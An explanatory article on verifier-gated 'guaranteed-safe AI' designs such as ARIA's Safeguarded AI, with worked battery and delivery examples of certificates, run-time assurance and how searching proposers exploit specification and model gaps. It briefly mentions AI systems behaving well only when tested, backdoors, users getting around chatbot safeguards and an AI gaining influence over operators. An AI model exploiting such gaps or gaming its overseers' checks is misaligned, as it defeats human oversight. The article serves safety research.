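# Verifier-gated action selection in guaranteed-safe AI

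## What is a verifier-gated AI system?

A verifier-gated AI system separates finding a plan from carrying it out, which most AI systems do together. A powerful program that need not be trusted proposes plans. A separate procedure checks each plan against a written safety standard, and only plans that pass may take effect. Researchers have proposed several such designs since 2022, known collectively as guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI). The best known is the original design of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research.

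The designs respond to a difficulty with goals: a machine needs a score to optimize, and the score people give it is nearly always a stand-in for what they want. Suppose a delivery company wants its customers to get their parcels promptly, so it scores each day's driving plan by the number of parcels that drivers scan as delivered before noon. A program that tries a few hundred orderings of the stops will return a sensible route. A much stronger program that can alter anything in the plan may find that drivers scan far more parcels per hour if they leave a whole street's parcels at the first house, which scores very well but isn't what anyone wanted.

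This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart introduced in 1975. A common wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The score looked reasonable because it matches what people want across the plans they ordinarily consider. But a search can push whatever the score omits to an extreme if doing so raises the score even slightly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that a measurable proxy for "harm" may track human judgement well in normal situations and still reliably diverge from it once a system optimizes against the proxy. The size of the divergence depends on the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly the search favours high-scoring plans over typical ones. The delivery company's score had the same flaw when the weak program used it, but that program never found the plans that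 exploit it.

### Separating search from permission

One response is to write a better score. Another is to assume the search will be strong and the score flawed, and to take away the searching program's power to act. In the delivery company, the planning program would send candidate plans to a checkpoint instead of sending instructions to drivers.

The planning program is then the *proposer*. The checkpoint needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how a plan changes the part of the world that matters to the task. Here it consists of a road map, travel times with their uncertainties, and the capacity of each van. The checkpoint also needs a *safety specification*, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The company might require that the probability of any parcel going to the wrong address, or of any driver spending more than nine hours at the wheel, be at most one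 in a thousand. The *verifier* is the procedure that works out whether a plan meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The proposer can make verification easier by attaching a *certificate*, which is evidence that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a formal proof. The *gate* (or gatekeeper) keeps a plan from the drivers until the verifier has approved it. All the plans that would get through make up the *pass set*.

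The plan that dumps a street's parcels at one house is now outside the pass set, however well it scores, but other bad plans may be inside it. The specification covers addresses and hours but not breakage, so a plan that has drivers throw parcels over garden walls without stopping will pass. This is a *specification gap*, a difference between what the specification permits and what its authors meant to permit. The map may also give a lane in the old town a travel time of two minutes when the real figure is fifteen. A plan that sends a van down the lane all day will then pass, even though its driver will be at the wheel for eleven hours. This is a *model gap*, a difference between the world model and the real world that changes whether a plan is safe. In both cases, the verifier's answer was correct for the specification and model that people supplied.

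### How the idea developed

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver of 1961 already separated the world model, specification and verifier. The new proposal in the 2020s was to use this separation on AI systems that might be more capable than the people overseeing them.

The general idea comes from *The Open Agency Model* (February 2023) by Eric Drexler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Drexler proposed dividing the work as an organization would, whereas much earlier writing on AI risk had imagined one powerful agent that forms its own plans in private and then acts on them. In his scheme, generative models produce many different plans on request, and people discard most of them. Independent critics help to select among the rest, and task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines. Drexler's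 example is travel planning, where the system's only action in the world is to make reservations. The components are roles that arbitrarily capable models could fill, so the scheme does not depend on keeping any of them weak. It contains no proofs. One reader objected in a comment that even if each component mostly does as people intend, together they could still form a system under pressure in the wrong direction, such as pressure to win a larger budget.

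The researcher David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, had published a more mathematical version two months earlier in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), although the 2024 paper credits Drexler with the underlying model. Dalrymple's version separated learning about the world and about people's wishes from planning, and both from acting. It used formal verification where Drexler's used critics. An algorithm would establish bounds on how a policy performs relative to the world model. Highly capable AI could speed up that algorithm but not affect whether its answers were right.

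Dalrymple acknowledged that the approach depends on three bets. Scientists would have to understand a world model accurate enough for the job. There would have to be a list of features, intelligible to people, whose near-absence makes a catastrophe unlikely. Checking would have to become feasible soon enough to matter. davidad's post adds that if any of these bets failed, the failure would show before deployment and be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is plausible for the checking, since a verifier that cannot finish checking approves nothing. It is much less plausible for the list of features, because every check may succeed even if the list omits something important.

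Dalrymple then gave up on specifying "value" in *A list of core AI safety problems*, posted in August 2023. A specification would instead describe the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a handful of bounded tasks such as supplying clean water.

The following month, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) explained in *Provably Safe Systems* why a checker might work against a system much more intelligent than itself. No system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and cheap, reliable hardware can check a proof. People can therefore demand a safety proof with every action that an inscrutable AI recommends, and can check it without knowing anything about the AI's motives. The approach is based on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. Such code comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain rules. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the practice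 to physical devices, so that a DNA synthesizer would not run and a drone would not fly without a valid proof.

This argument about proofs is hard to fault, but it makes safety depend on the specification, because a flawless proof that a plan meets a bad specification doesn't make the plan safe. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this, and want people to keep control of writing specifications, with AI assistance. They would start with easier requirements than "don't drive humanity extinct". For example, they point out that it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

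In February 2024 these ideas gained a funder, ARIA, and Dalrymple's plan, previously called the Open Agency Architecture, was renamed Safeguarded AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, describes a gatekeeper that would keep an autonomous AI agent within agreed limits for a given application. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, would do much of the work. Some would help experts write the world model and the specification, others would search for proofs, and another would be the starting point for a controller suited to verification. The first demonstrations were to come from narrow domains, with candidates including electricity grid balancing, clinical trial optimization and last-mile delivery routing. ARIA launched the programme on this plan and changed its course in 2025 and 2026.

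### The definition

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* followed in May 2024. Its seventeen authors include Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio and Russell are two of the most prominent AI researchers to have warned of catastrophic risk. At the Bletchley Summit, the UK government's AI safety meeting in November 2023, four of the seventeen had discovered how similar their research plans were.

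On their definition, a GS AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together. Three conditions apply:

- The specification encodes the risks that society is prepared to accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A formal proof would do, and so would a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation increases.
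- The world model covers every potential future effect that bears on the specification. Where feasible it errs on the side of including too many.

An appendix puts this in symbols. A policy π takes the history of past observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a *credal set*, which is a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the evidence often does not single out one distribution. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and a verifier V computes or estimates that number. A GS AI system is the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, provided that V(π, m) falls in some permissible set. For the delivery company, ψ could be the highest probability of a violation under any distribution in the model, and the permissible set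 would run from 0 to 0.001.

The definition deliberately leaves out how π was found. Dalrymple and colleagues describe their approach as agnostic about how the core AI system came to be. The guarantee is the same for a route that a dispatcher sketched by hand and for one that a superhuman search picked out of a trillion. This is why the scheme is attractive for untrusted systems, but it also means that the guarantee takes no account of optimization pressure.

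### The case against relying on tests

This machinery is needed because testing alone is not good enough. AI companies rely mainly on evaluations, which put a fixed set of questions to a model and measure how often its answers are unsafe, and on red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Dalrymple grants that both methods find real problems, but a clean result provides very little confidence about prompts outside the set tested. Users also build models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, which creates many more conditions that no evaluator has tried. Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee that covers an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, which no finite sample can provide by itself.

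Dalrymple and colleagues give examples of how testing can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A million safe miles in a driverless car suggest a failure rate below one in a million, but only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars as they get used to them. A developer can also hide a backdoor in a model that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. The worst problem for testers is that a system might recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and failure rates fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

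The case against tests is stronger than the case for proofs, because a proof about a world model also rests on an assumption, that the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how model error weakens the proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in ten thousand per step, over ten thousand steps, that lower bound is only about 37%. They reply that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets outsiders dispute those beliefs. They also want tests to continue alongside proofs. This position is reasonable, but it means that the word "guaranteed" applies to the real world only with qualification.

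### Limiting plans and limiting search

Another way to deal with Goodhart's law is to reduce the optimization pressure. *Mild optimization* means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for extreme ways to achieve it. A mild route planner would stop once it found a plan that delivers most of the parcels before noon. A flawed score does less damage to such a planner's work, because the search seldom reaches the strange plans for which the score doesn't reflect what people want. Mildness is hard to define, because an instruction to accept any plan that delivers 95% of parcels on time also admits a plan that delivers 99.9999% of them by bizarre means.

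A gate limits which plans may run but does not, by itself, limit how hard the proposer searches. A mild planner with no gate might choose a harmful plan by chance. A maximizing planner behind a gate can run only plans in the pass set, but it can search all of them and submit the one that scores highest. If the gate blocks 90% of a million candidate plans, the maximizer can still choose the highest-scoring of the remaining 100,000, which will probably be an unusual plan.

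A commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 post thought there were grounds for saying either that a gate restricts optimization or that it redirects it. The case for restriction is that the verifier tests each policy against a set of models, so a policy with a hidden harmful effect should fail in at least one of them. If that works, the remaining policies should show a new kind of optimization that is "somehow more mild". The commenter reported that Dalrymple agreed and hoped to demonstrate this in a small example.

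The argument for redirection starts from the same commenter's remark that anything capable of finding such a policy is also "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". On this view, the pressure continues inside the pass set after the gate blocks the worst plans, and it concentrates on the specification gaps and model gaps. A route planner that may no longer leave a street's parcels at one house turns to the garden walls and the lane with the wrong travel time, because it can still gain points there.

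## How does a proposed plan get approved and carried out?

In Dalrymple's 2024 Safeguarded AI design, people first build a world model and write a specification, with help from AI systems. One AI system then trains or searches for a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and another searches for a certificate that the policy meets the specification. If a checker finds the certificate valid, the policy goes into operation under monitoring, with a backup controller ready to take over.

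An invented example illustrates each step. A town runs on wind and solar power, and a large battery absorbs the difference between supply and demand. If the battery becomes completely full or empty, it can no longer do this, and the town loses power. An AI controller keeps the charge in a useful range by scheduling trades with a neighbouring grid. The town also has a gas turbine that can do the battery's job, but it is expensive to run and takes fifteen minutes to start.

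### The model and the specification

Let x be the battery's charge above half, in percentage points, so that it is full at x = 50 and empty at x = −50. Each hour, the controller's trades change x by an amount the engineers can calculate, and an unpredictable imbalance w changes it further. From past records, the engineers conclude that w averages zero whatever happened in earlier hours, and that its variance is at most 0.25, so a typical swing is at most about half a point. They don't know the exact distribution, so their world model contains every distribution that meets those two conditions, which makes it a simple credal set. In some of these distributions, w is nearly always zero but on rare occasions enormous, as it might be when a transmission line fails.

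For a real grid, Dalrymple wanted AI systems to draft much of the model by extracting physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and scientific papers. People would review every proposed change as programmers review code. These assistants would stay at roughly human level, while the systems that search for policies and proofs could be "strongly superhuman". The division makes sense, since people have to understand the model but not the search. It also means that the strongest optimizer is optimizing against a target that people and weaker systems wrote.

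The thesis gives an example of a specification. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

P( for some person v: Harmed(v) under AIController, and not Harmed(v) under DoNothing ) < 10⁻⁴

The test compares two hypothetical runs of the world model, one with the AI controller and one with the AI doing nothing. Both runs use the same random draw of everything unknown about the future, such as the weather and people's demand for power. A draw counts against the controller only if someone is harmed in the first run and the same person is unharmed in the second. The probability of such a draw must be below one in ten thousand.

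Because the test compares the controller with doing nothing, the controller doesn't fail when a storm would have cut off the town anyway. An AI that does nothing has a harm probability of exactly zero and passes automatically, so a separate specification has to describe success at the task. The formula also counts harm person by person, so a controller that saves a hospital's supply ten times and cuts off one household once has still harmed that household. A controller that could easily have prevented a disaster but didn't has harmed nobody under this formula.

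For the battery, doing nothing means leaving it idle while the turbine runs. The engineers cautiously assume that the turbine would always have kept the power on, so they count every blackout caused by a full or empty battery as harm. They set a limit of 0.001 for each four-hour approval period.

### The pass set

The model, the specification and the time limit together determine which plans may run. If M is the set of models, T the length of the approval period and p the highest acceptable probability of harm, the pass set is:

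Pass(M, T, p) = { π : P(harm within T | π, m) ≤ p for every m in M }

Here π is a plan or policy. Because the condition must hold for every model in M, a plan fails if its probability of harm is too high under even one of them. Adding models to M, lengthening T or lowering p can remove plans from the approved set but never add any. The formula doesn't determine which approved plan the proposer will pick.

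The formula describes what a perfect verifier would approve. Such a verifier would be *sound*, approving no plan that violates the specification in the model, and *complete*, approving every plan that meets it. Practical verifiers aim to be sound but not complete. They approve only the plans in the pass set for which somebody has found a proof in time.

### Finding a policy and a proof

The proposer now looks for a policy that does the job and that a verifier can check. Dalrymple planned to adapt a frontier model with a variant of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses random trial runs, and the variant would add cases in which the verifier had found a violation, so that the next version of the policy does better on them. These cases also help locate the edge of the pass set.

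A separate search produces the safety certificate. That search may need to be superhuman, but a short program that people can understand and verify by hand can check the certificate. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying 83 by 97.

Tegmark and Omohundro argued that the system that searches for the proof need not be trustworthy. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. The programme no longer follows its original plan, but Nora Ammann's 2026 revision of the thesis keeps this idea, with AI still doing the hard work of search "while the checker stays small and trusted".

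People who rely on the checker must still trust, among other things, that the running software matches the system in the proof. A proof about a neural network concerns a mathematical function, and the program that runs on a chip may differ slightly from that function. Dalrymple listed a tool for guaranteeing the match only as a "stretch goal". An untrusted prover can also influence what happens by looking for proofs of some plans and neglecting others.

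### A certificate at work

Suppose the proposer submits a *steady plan* for the battery. Every hour the controller trades enough power to remove a fifth of the deviation from half charge, so the next value of x is 0.8x + w. With it comes a *barrier certificate*, a function B that assigns a danger score to each state. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, give conditions for a valid one. B must never be negative, and:

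- B(x) is at most γ in every possible starting state.
- B(x) is at least 1 in every harmful state.
- From any state, the expected value of B rises by at most c in one step.

The probability of reaching a harmful state within T steps is then at most γ + cT, because the average score after T steps is at most γ + cT. A quantity that is never negative and averages 0.001 can reach 1 at most one time in a thousand. The theorem extends this bound from the final step to the whole run of T steps.

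The proposer offers B(x) = x²/2500. The checker goes through the conditions:

- The plan starts with the battery within one point of half charge, so γ = 1/2500 = 0.0004.
- When the battery is full or empty, x² = 2500 and B = 1, as required.
- After one step the expected score is at most (0.64x² + 0.25)/2500. That exceeds the old score by no more than 0.25/2500, so c = 0.0001.

The bound over four hours is 0.0004 + 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0008, which is below 0.001, so the gate approves the plan. If the proposer had claimed a smaller c to get a better bound, the checker would have found the error in the last line.

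*On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) contrasts barrier certificates with dynamic programming, which computes the probability of safety exactly, stage by stage, but requires too much computation for large systems. A barrier certificate gives only a bound on that probability, but it avoids the full calculation.

Suppose the proposer submits a *trading plan* that earns much more money. It charges the battery to 95% in the afternoon, holds it there for the last hour of the approval period and sells the power at the evening peak. In one distribution in the engineers' set, w is +5 with probability 0.005, −5 with probability 0.005, and zero otherwise, which gives a variance of exactly 0.25. Starting from 95%, a swing of +5 fills the battery, so the probability of a blackout in that hour is about 0.005, five times the limit. The plan is therefore outside the pass set, so no valid proof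 of it exists and the gate refuses it. This refusal depends on the engineers' caution about w, because if they had assumed a bell curve with the same variance, a five-point swing would have been ten standard deviations from the average and the trading plan would have passed easily.

Other certificates prove that a system will reach its goal as well as avoid harm. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) introduced one, the *reach-avoid supermartingale*, in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*. It gives each state a score V, which must be 1 or less where the system starts. If the required probability of success is q, V must be at least 1/(1 − q) in every harmful state, which is 1,000 for q = 0.999. The expected value of V must also fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system reaches its goal or V exceeds that threshold. These conditions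 guarantee, with no time limit, that the system has a probability of at least q of reaching its goal without entering a harmful state. Žikelić and colleagues trained a neural network to serve as V, together with the policy, and formally checked the result. Their method worked on three control tasks. It needs a bounded state space and dynamics without sudden jumps, and the world models for ambitious uses of AI may have neither.

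### How much different verifiers establish

A mathematical proof is the best kind of evidence, but often nobody can find one. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Provides no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that results are comparable across systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more cases |
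| 4 | Generates new tests in response to the system's outputs |
| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states to choose tests |
| 6 | Estimates probabilities by a method that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Adds a targeted search for failures to level 6 |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Proves an upper bound on the probability of failure |
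| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They count levels 8, 9 and 10 as strong. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since people can rely on a short checker instead of reading the proof. The battery certificate would reach level 10.

Testing the steady plan by simulation, as at the lower levels, gives a weaker guarantee than the certificate. If 3,000 simulated four-hour periods all pass without a blackout, the engineers can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.001, but only for the distribution of w in their simulator. The certificate covers every distribution in the set.

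The definition of GS AI is more permissive than this list of strong levels because it accepts an estimate that becomes correct only as computation increases. In a later version of the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple widened the programme to include level 7 because it was uncertain whether AI could find enough proofs. This weakens the gate against a powerful proposer, since the estimate available when a plan is checked may be too low for some plans, and a strong search could find them. A sound proof leaves no such errors to find, although gaps in the specification and the model remain.

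### Why short approval periods help

The engineers would prefer to approve the steady plan once a day, but over 24 hours the certificate gives 0.0004 + 24 × 0.0001 = 0.0028, which is over the limit. A better proof would not help, because the set of models includes one in which w is +50 or −50 with a total probability of 0.0001 each hour and zero otherwise. Any such shock fills or empties a battery that starts at half charge, and the probability of at least one in 24 hours is about 0.0024, still over the limit. The controller is therefore in the pass set for four hours but not for a day.

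With no time limit, a blackout in that model is certain eventually. Jagtap and colleagues faced the same problem in a more general setting. Earlier barrier certificates for unlimited time required random disturbances to die away once the system settled, which never happens on a power grid. The newer certificates let the expected score rise by c at each step, so they can handle ongoing disturbances, but only for a limited period.

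Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a fixed period. Unless it passed verification again before the period ended, it would shut down or move to a safe mode. This time limit reduces the number of possible futures that the verifier has to consider. It also lets each check begin from a fresh measurement of the world, so early errors in the model have less time to build up. Time limits especially help methods that replace a continuous system with a finite table of states. As Žikelić and colleagues point out, the errors in these methods accumulate at each step, so a longer period requires a bigger table.

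Short periods make proofs easier, but they don't by themselves make a year of operation safer. A year contains 2,190 four-hour periods, and at a risk of up to 0.001 each, the risks add up to more than 2, which gives no guarantee against a blackout during the year. To keep the yearly probability below 1%, the engineers would need a limit of about 0.0000046 per period. The steady plan's bound of 0.0008 is more than 170 times too high.

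Checking only a short period can also miss slow damage. If frequent charging wears out the battery and causes a fire two years later, no four-hour check will detect the problem unless the specification limits wear as well as blackouts. Short checks would also miss an AI system that gained a little more influence over its operators in each approved period, unless the specification limited that influence.

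### Deployment, monitoring and the backup

Dalrymple wanted groups of affected people to make the final decision on whether to put a policy with a valid certificate into operation, using the proved bounds to judge whether its benefits exceed its risks. After approval, monitoring software compares incoming data with the world model, and especially with the assumptions behind the proof.

In the battery's case, the crucial assumption is that w has a variance of at most 0.25. Suppose new wind farms raise the typical swing from half a point to a full point. The variance is then 1, c rises to 0.0004, and the bound for four hours becomes 0.0020, double the limit. The engineers could detect this change from a few days of data, but monitoring would be little help in checking the assumed probability of the rare shocks. At 0.0001 per hour, a shock happens about once in fourteen months, so the engineers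 could watch for a long time before discovering that the true probability was several times higher.

When monitoring finds a problem or an approval runs out, a *backup controller* has to take over and be able to bring the system to a safe state. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a self-driving car would not be safe if its controller simply switched off in traffic. In their driving example, the backup has a smaller specification to meet and relies on weaker assumptions about the road. It can perform poorly in other respects because it is only required to keep the system safe.

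The town's backup is to start the turbine and then disconnect the battery. The turbine takes fifteen minutes to start. At full power, the battery's charge changes by 50 percentage points an hour, or 12.5 points in that time. The backup therefore works from any charge between 12.5% and 87.5%, whatever the distribution of w.

One morning a line fails and pushes the charge up to 62%. At 11:30, half an hour before its approval expires, the controller applies to run the steady plan for another four hours. The old certificate no longer works, because the starting score is now 12²/2500, or about 0.058. A better certificate exists, which measures how far the charge strays from its expected path back to half, rather than its distance from half. That deviation starts at zero and has to reach at least 38 points before the battery is full or empty, so the bound is 4 × 0.25/38², or about 0.0007, and the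 plan is in the pass set. But the search doesn't find this certificate by 11:45, the latest the turbine can start and still take over by noon, so the gate hands control to the backup, which keeps the town's power on, but the town pays for gas it did not need to burn.

### Checking each action instead

The gate can instead check each action just before it takes effect, rather than checking a whole policy before it runs. Engineers already do this in aircraft and other machines, and call it *run-time assurance*. In its basic form, a monitor checks an unverified controller's commands before they reach the machine, and a backup takes over when the next command would be dangerous.

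The monitor must check whether the system can stay safe after the next state, as well as whether that state is itself harmful. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but braking can't save it. The paper therefore distinguishes the states that satisfy the safety rules now from a smaller *safe set*, from which the controls can keep satisfying those rules indefinitely. Likewise, the battery at 95% isn't full, but it could be full before the turbine starts.

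A monitor that checks the battery every minute can let a command through if the charge is sure to stay within the backup's range until the next check, and start the turbine otherwise. The charge changes by at most 0.83 points in a minute. If it is 86%, it can't exceed 86.83% before the next check, which is within range, so the monitor lets the command through. At 87% it might reach 87.83%, which is out of range, so the monitor starts the turbine, and the charge is at most 99.5% when the turbine takes over. Under this rule the trading plan could run until the battery was about 87% full. The engineers would need to know only the battery's maximum power and the turbine's starting time, and wouldn't need a certificate for the plan or an estimate of w.

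The older *Simplex* architecture works in this way. It has an advanced controller that nobody has verified, a simpler baseline controller and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers have to verify both the baseline and the decision module in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for a verified baseline. In their version:

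1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller extends it into a sequence of commands that should keep the system safe permanently, such as pulling over and stopping.
3. The decision module checks the whole sequence against the system model. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the check fails or takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last sequence it stored.

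The safety proof is by induction. If the system starts with a safe sequence stored, and the module replaces it only with another safe sequence, then there is always a safe sequence to follow. This holds even if both controllers are faulty or hostile. Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on neural networks that steer groups of F-16 aircraft. The networks caused a collision on their own, but with the decision module, fifteen aircraft crossed a circle while staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

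Dalrymple cites this design as one way to build the gatekeeper, but requires only that the backup be "very likely" to succeed. Small risks then add up over many checks. If each check has a one in ten thousand chance of wrongly approving an unrecoverable action, 240 checks over four hours bring the total to about 2.4%. Žikelić and colleagues make the same criticism of some *shields*, as run-time filters are called in reinforcement learning. When each check is only statistically reliable, the guarantee weakens over a long run. A shield can also operate during training, and the policy then never takes the actions that the verifier would reject.

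Checking actions one at a time is especially well suited to untrusted AI. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the safety check gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, because it never examines the controller's workings. A proof about a whole policy has to cover everything the policy might do, which may be impossible for a very large neural network. Run-time assurance has also worked in practice. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn of nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system took control and pulled it out of a dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

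That pilot survived because engineers know how an aircraft moves and because pulling up is nearly always the right response to approaching ground. Similarly, a car can stop at the roadside and a drone can land. A comparable fallback is much harder to name for an AI system that designs drugs, writes widely used software or advises a government. Once a laboratory has released an organism or a company has published dangerous instructions, no backup controller can undo the effects. For such actions, the gate has to verify before the first step that all the consequences are acceptable, which requires the long-range world model that run-time checks were supposed to make unnecessary.

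## What does an imperfect gate do to the search behind it?

A gate that rarely makes mistakes protects people well against a proposer that submits ordinary plans, but it may protect them very little against a proposer that searches thousands of approved plans for the highest score. The difference depends on how many of the approved plans are unsafe and how well those plans score.

### Safe plans and false passes

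Let S be the set of plans that are safe in reality, meaning that carrying them out would meet the standard people had in mind when they wrote the specification. A plan with a small risk of harm can be in S, provided they meant to accept that much risk. The pass set then splits in two:

Pass = (Pass ∩ S) ∪ (Pass \ S)

Plans in Pass ∩ S are safe and pass the gate. Plans in Pass \ S are *false passes*, meaning they pass the gate but are unsafe. Examples are the delivery company's plans to throw parcels over garden walls and to send a van down the old-town lane all day. If the verifier is sound, every false pass comes from a specification gap or a model gap.

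Suppose 10% of the raw plans that the company's planner generates are unsafe. The gate approves 0.1% of the unsafe plans and only 50% of the safe ones, because nobody finds proofs for the other half in time. Out of a million raw plans, 100 unsafe ones and 450,000 safe ones pass. About 0.022% of approved plans are unsafe, so the gate has cut the unsafe share by a factor of about 450.

The 0.022% figure is an average over the plans that this planner happens to generate. Which plans reach the drivers also depends on how the proposer chooses among them.

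### Submitting typical plans

The mildest proposer generates and submits one plan at a time until the gate approves one, which takes 2.2 attempts on average. The approved plan has a 0.022% probability of being unsafe, regardless of how many attempts it took.

Repeated attempts don't make the gate more accurate, however. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests but failed a much larger hidden set. Some of these models could not have matched a strong model's single attempt even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

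Stroebl and colleagues also found that the rate of false positives rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent of the last. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and a program that passes on one of the remaining hard tasks is more likely to be wrong. When they assumed that a bug does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined.

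*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If α is the share of attempts that are correct, ε the probability that the verifier approves an incorrect one, and ρ the share of all attempts that it approves, then the probability that an approved attempt is incorrect is (1 − α)ε/ρ. For the delivery company this is 0.1 × 0.001/0.45, or 0.022% again. Suppose that in the week before Christmas the schedule is so tight that the gate approves only one raw plan in a thousand, while 10% of raw plans are still unsafe and the gate still approves 0.1% of those. An approved plan then has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the same as a raw plan, because the gate approves safe and unsafe plans at the same rate.

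### Taking the best of N

A more ambitious proposer collects N approved plans and submits the one with the highest score. The worst case for the company is that every false pass outscores every safe plan. The proposer's choice is then safe only if there is no false pass among the N, so if f is the share of false passes,

P(unsafe) = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

When f is 0.022%, the best of 1,000 approved plans is unsafe about 20% of the time, and the best of 10,000 about 89% of the time. At N = 474 the risk reaches 10%, the same as running a randomly chosen plan without the gate. The gate divides the risk by roughly 450, but choosing the best of N approved plans can multiply it by up to N.

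The gate still helps in this case. The proposer has to generate about 2,200 plans to get 1,000 approved, and about 220 of the 2,200 are unsafe. Without the gate, the highest-scoring plan would almost certainly be unsafe.

The worst case is a strong assumption, because delivering parcels badly does not always deliver more of them. The table shows how the risk changes if the scores of safe plans follow a bell curve and the scores of false passes follow various distributions.

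| How false passes score | One typical plan | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always above every safe plan | 0.022% | 20% | 89% |
| Same average as safe plans, twice the spread | 0.022% | 1.2% | 6% |
| One standard deviation higher on average, same spread | 0.022% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Exactly like safe plans | 0.022% | 0.022% | 0.022% |

The second row is the most worrying. False passes are no better than safe plans on average, so an engineer who compared averages would see no problem. But their scores vary more, so they make up a growing share of the very highest scores. Real false passes could plausibly be like this, because breaking an unwritten rule allows a wider range of plans, including useless ones.

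*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a related result about the gap between a score and the true goal. Whether heavy optimization of the score is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how often the gap takes extreme values, and long tails make harm more likely. A gate might shorten the tail by removing the worst plans, but its overall error rate doesn't show whether it has.

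### Searching the whole pass set

A proposer that maximizes over the entire pass set always submits the highest-scoring plan, so f is irrelevant. It will submit a false pass that scores highest even if that is the only one among a trillion approved plans, but it will never submit false passes that score below a safe plan, however many there are.

For a maximizer, a gate can therefore help, do nothing or make matters worse, depending on which plans it removes. Suppose the best plan is safe, but nobody finds a proof of its safety in time, and the second-best plan passes the gate but throws parcels over garden walls. The gate blocks the best plan, so the company ends up with broken parcels. This can happen only because practical verifiers are incomplete, meaning that they fail to approve some safe plans.

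No real search covers every plan, so actual proposers fall between best-of-N and this limit. A search that follows promising leads can find plans that random generation would produce once in a billion tries, so its effective N can be very large even though it generates far fewer plans.

### Learning from the verdicts

The fourth proposer learns from the verifier's answers. Its distribution of raw plans changes, so neither the 10% nor the 0.1% stays fixed.

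Training a planner on the gate's decisions can make the planner safer. Suppose the company retrains its planner to imitate all approved plans equally. Only 0.022% of the new planner's plans are then unsafe, and nearly all of its plans pass the gate. The planner has learned to avoid the mistakes the gate catches, without favouring the mistakes the gate misses.

The outcome is different if the training also rewards high scores. Suppose that in each round an unsafe plan that passes is twice as likely as an approved safe plan to serve as an example for the next version, because it scores better. The odds of a plan being unsafe start at 1 to 4,500 and double every round. After ten rounds about 19% of plans are unsafe, and after twelve about 48%, and all of these unsafe plans pass. The verifier judges each plan as it did before, but the planner now produces far more of the plans that the verifier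 wrongly approves.

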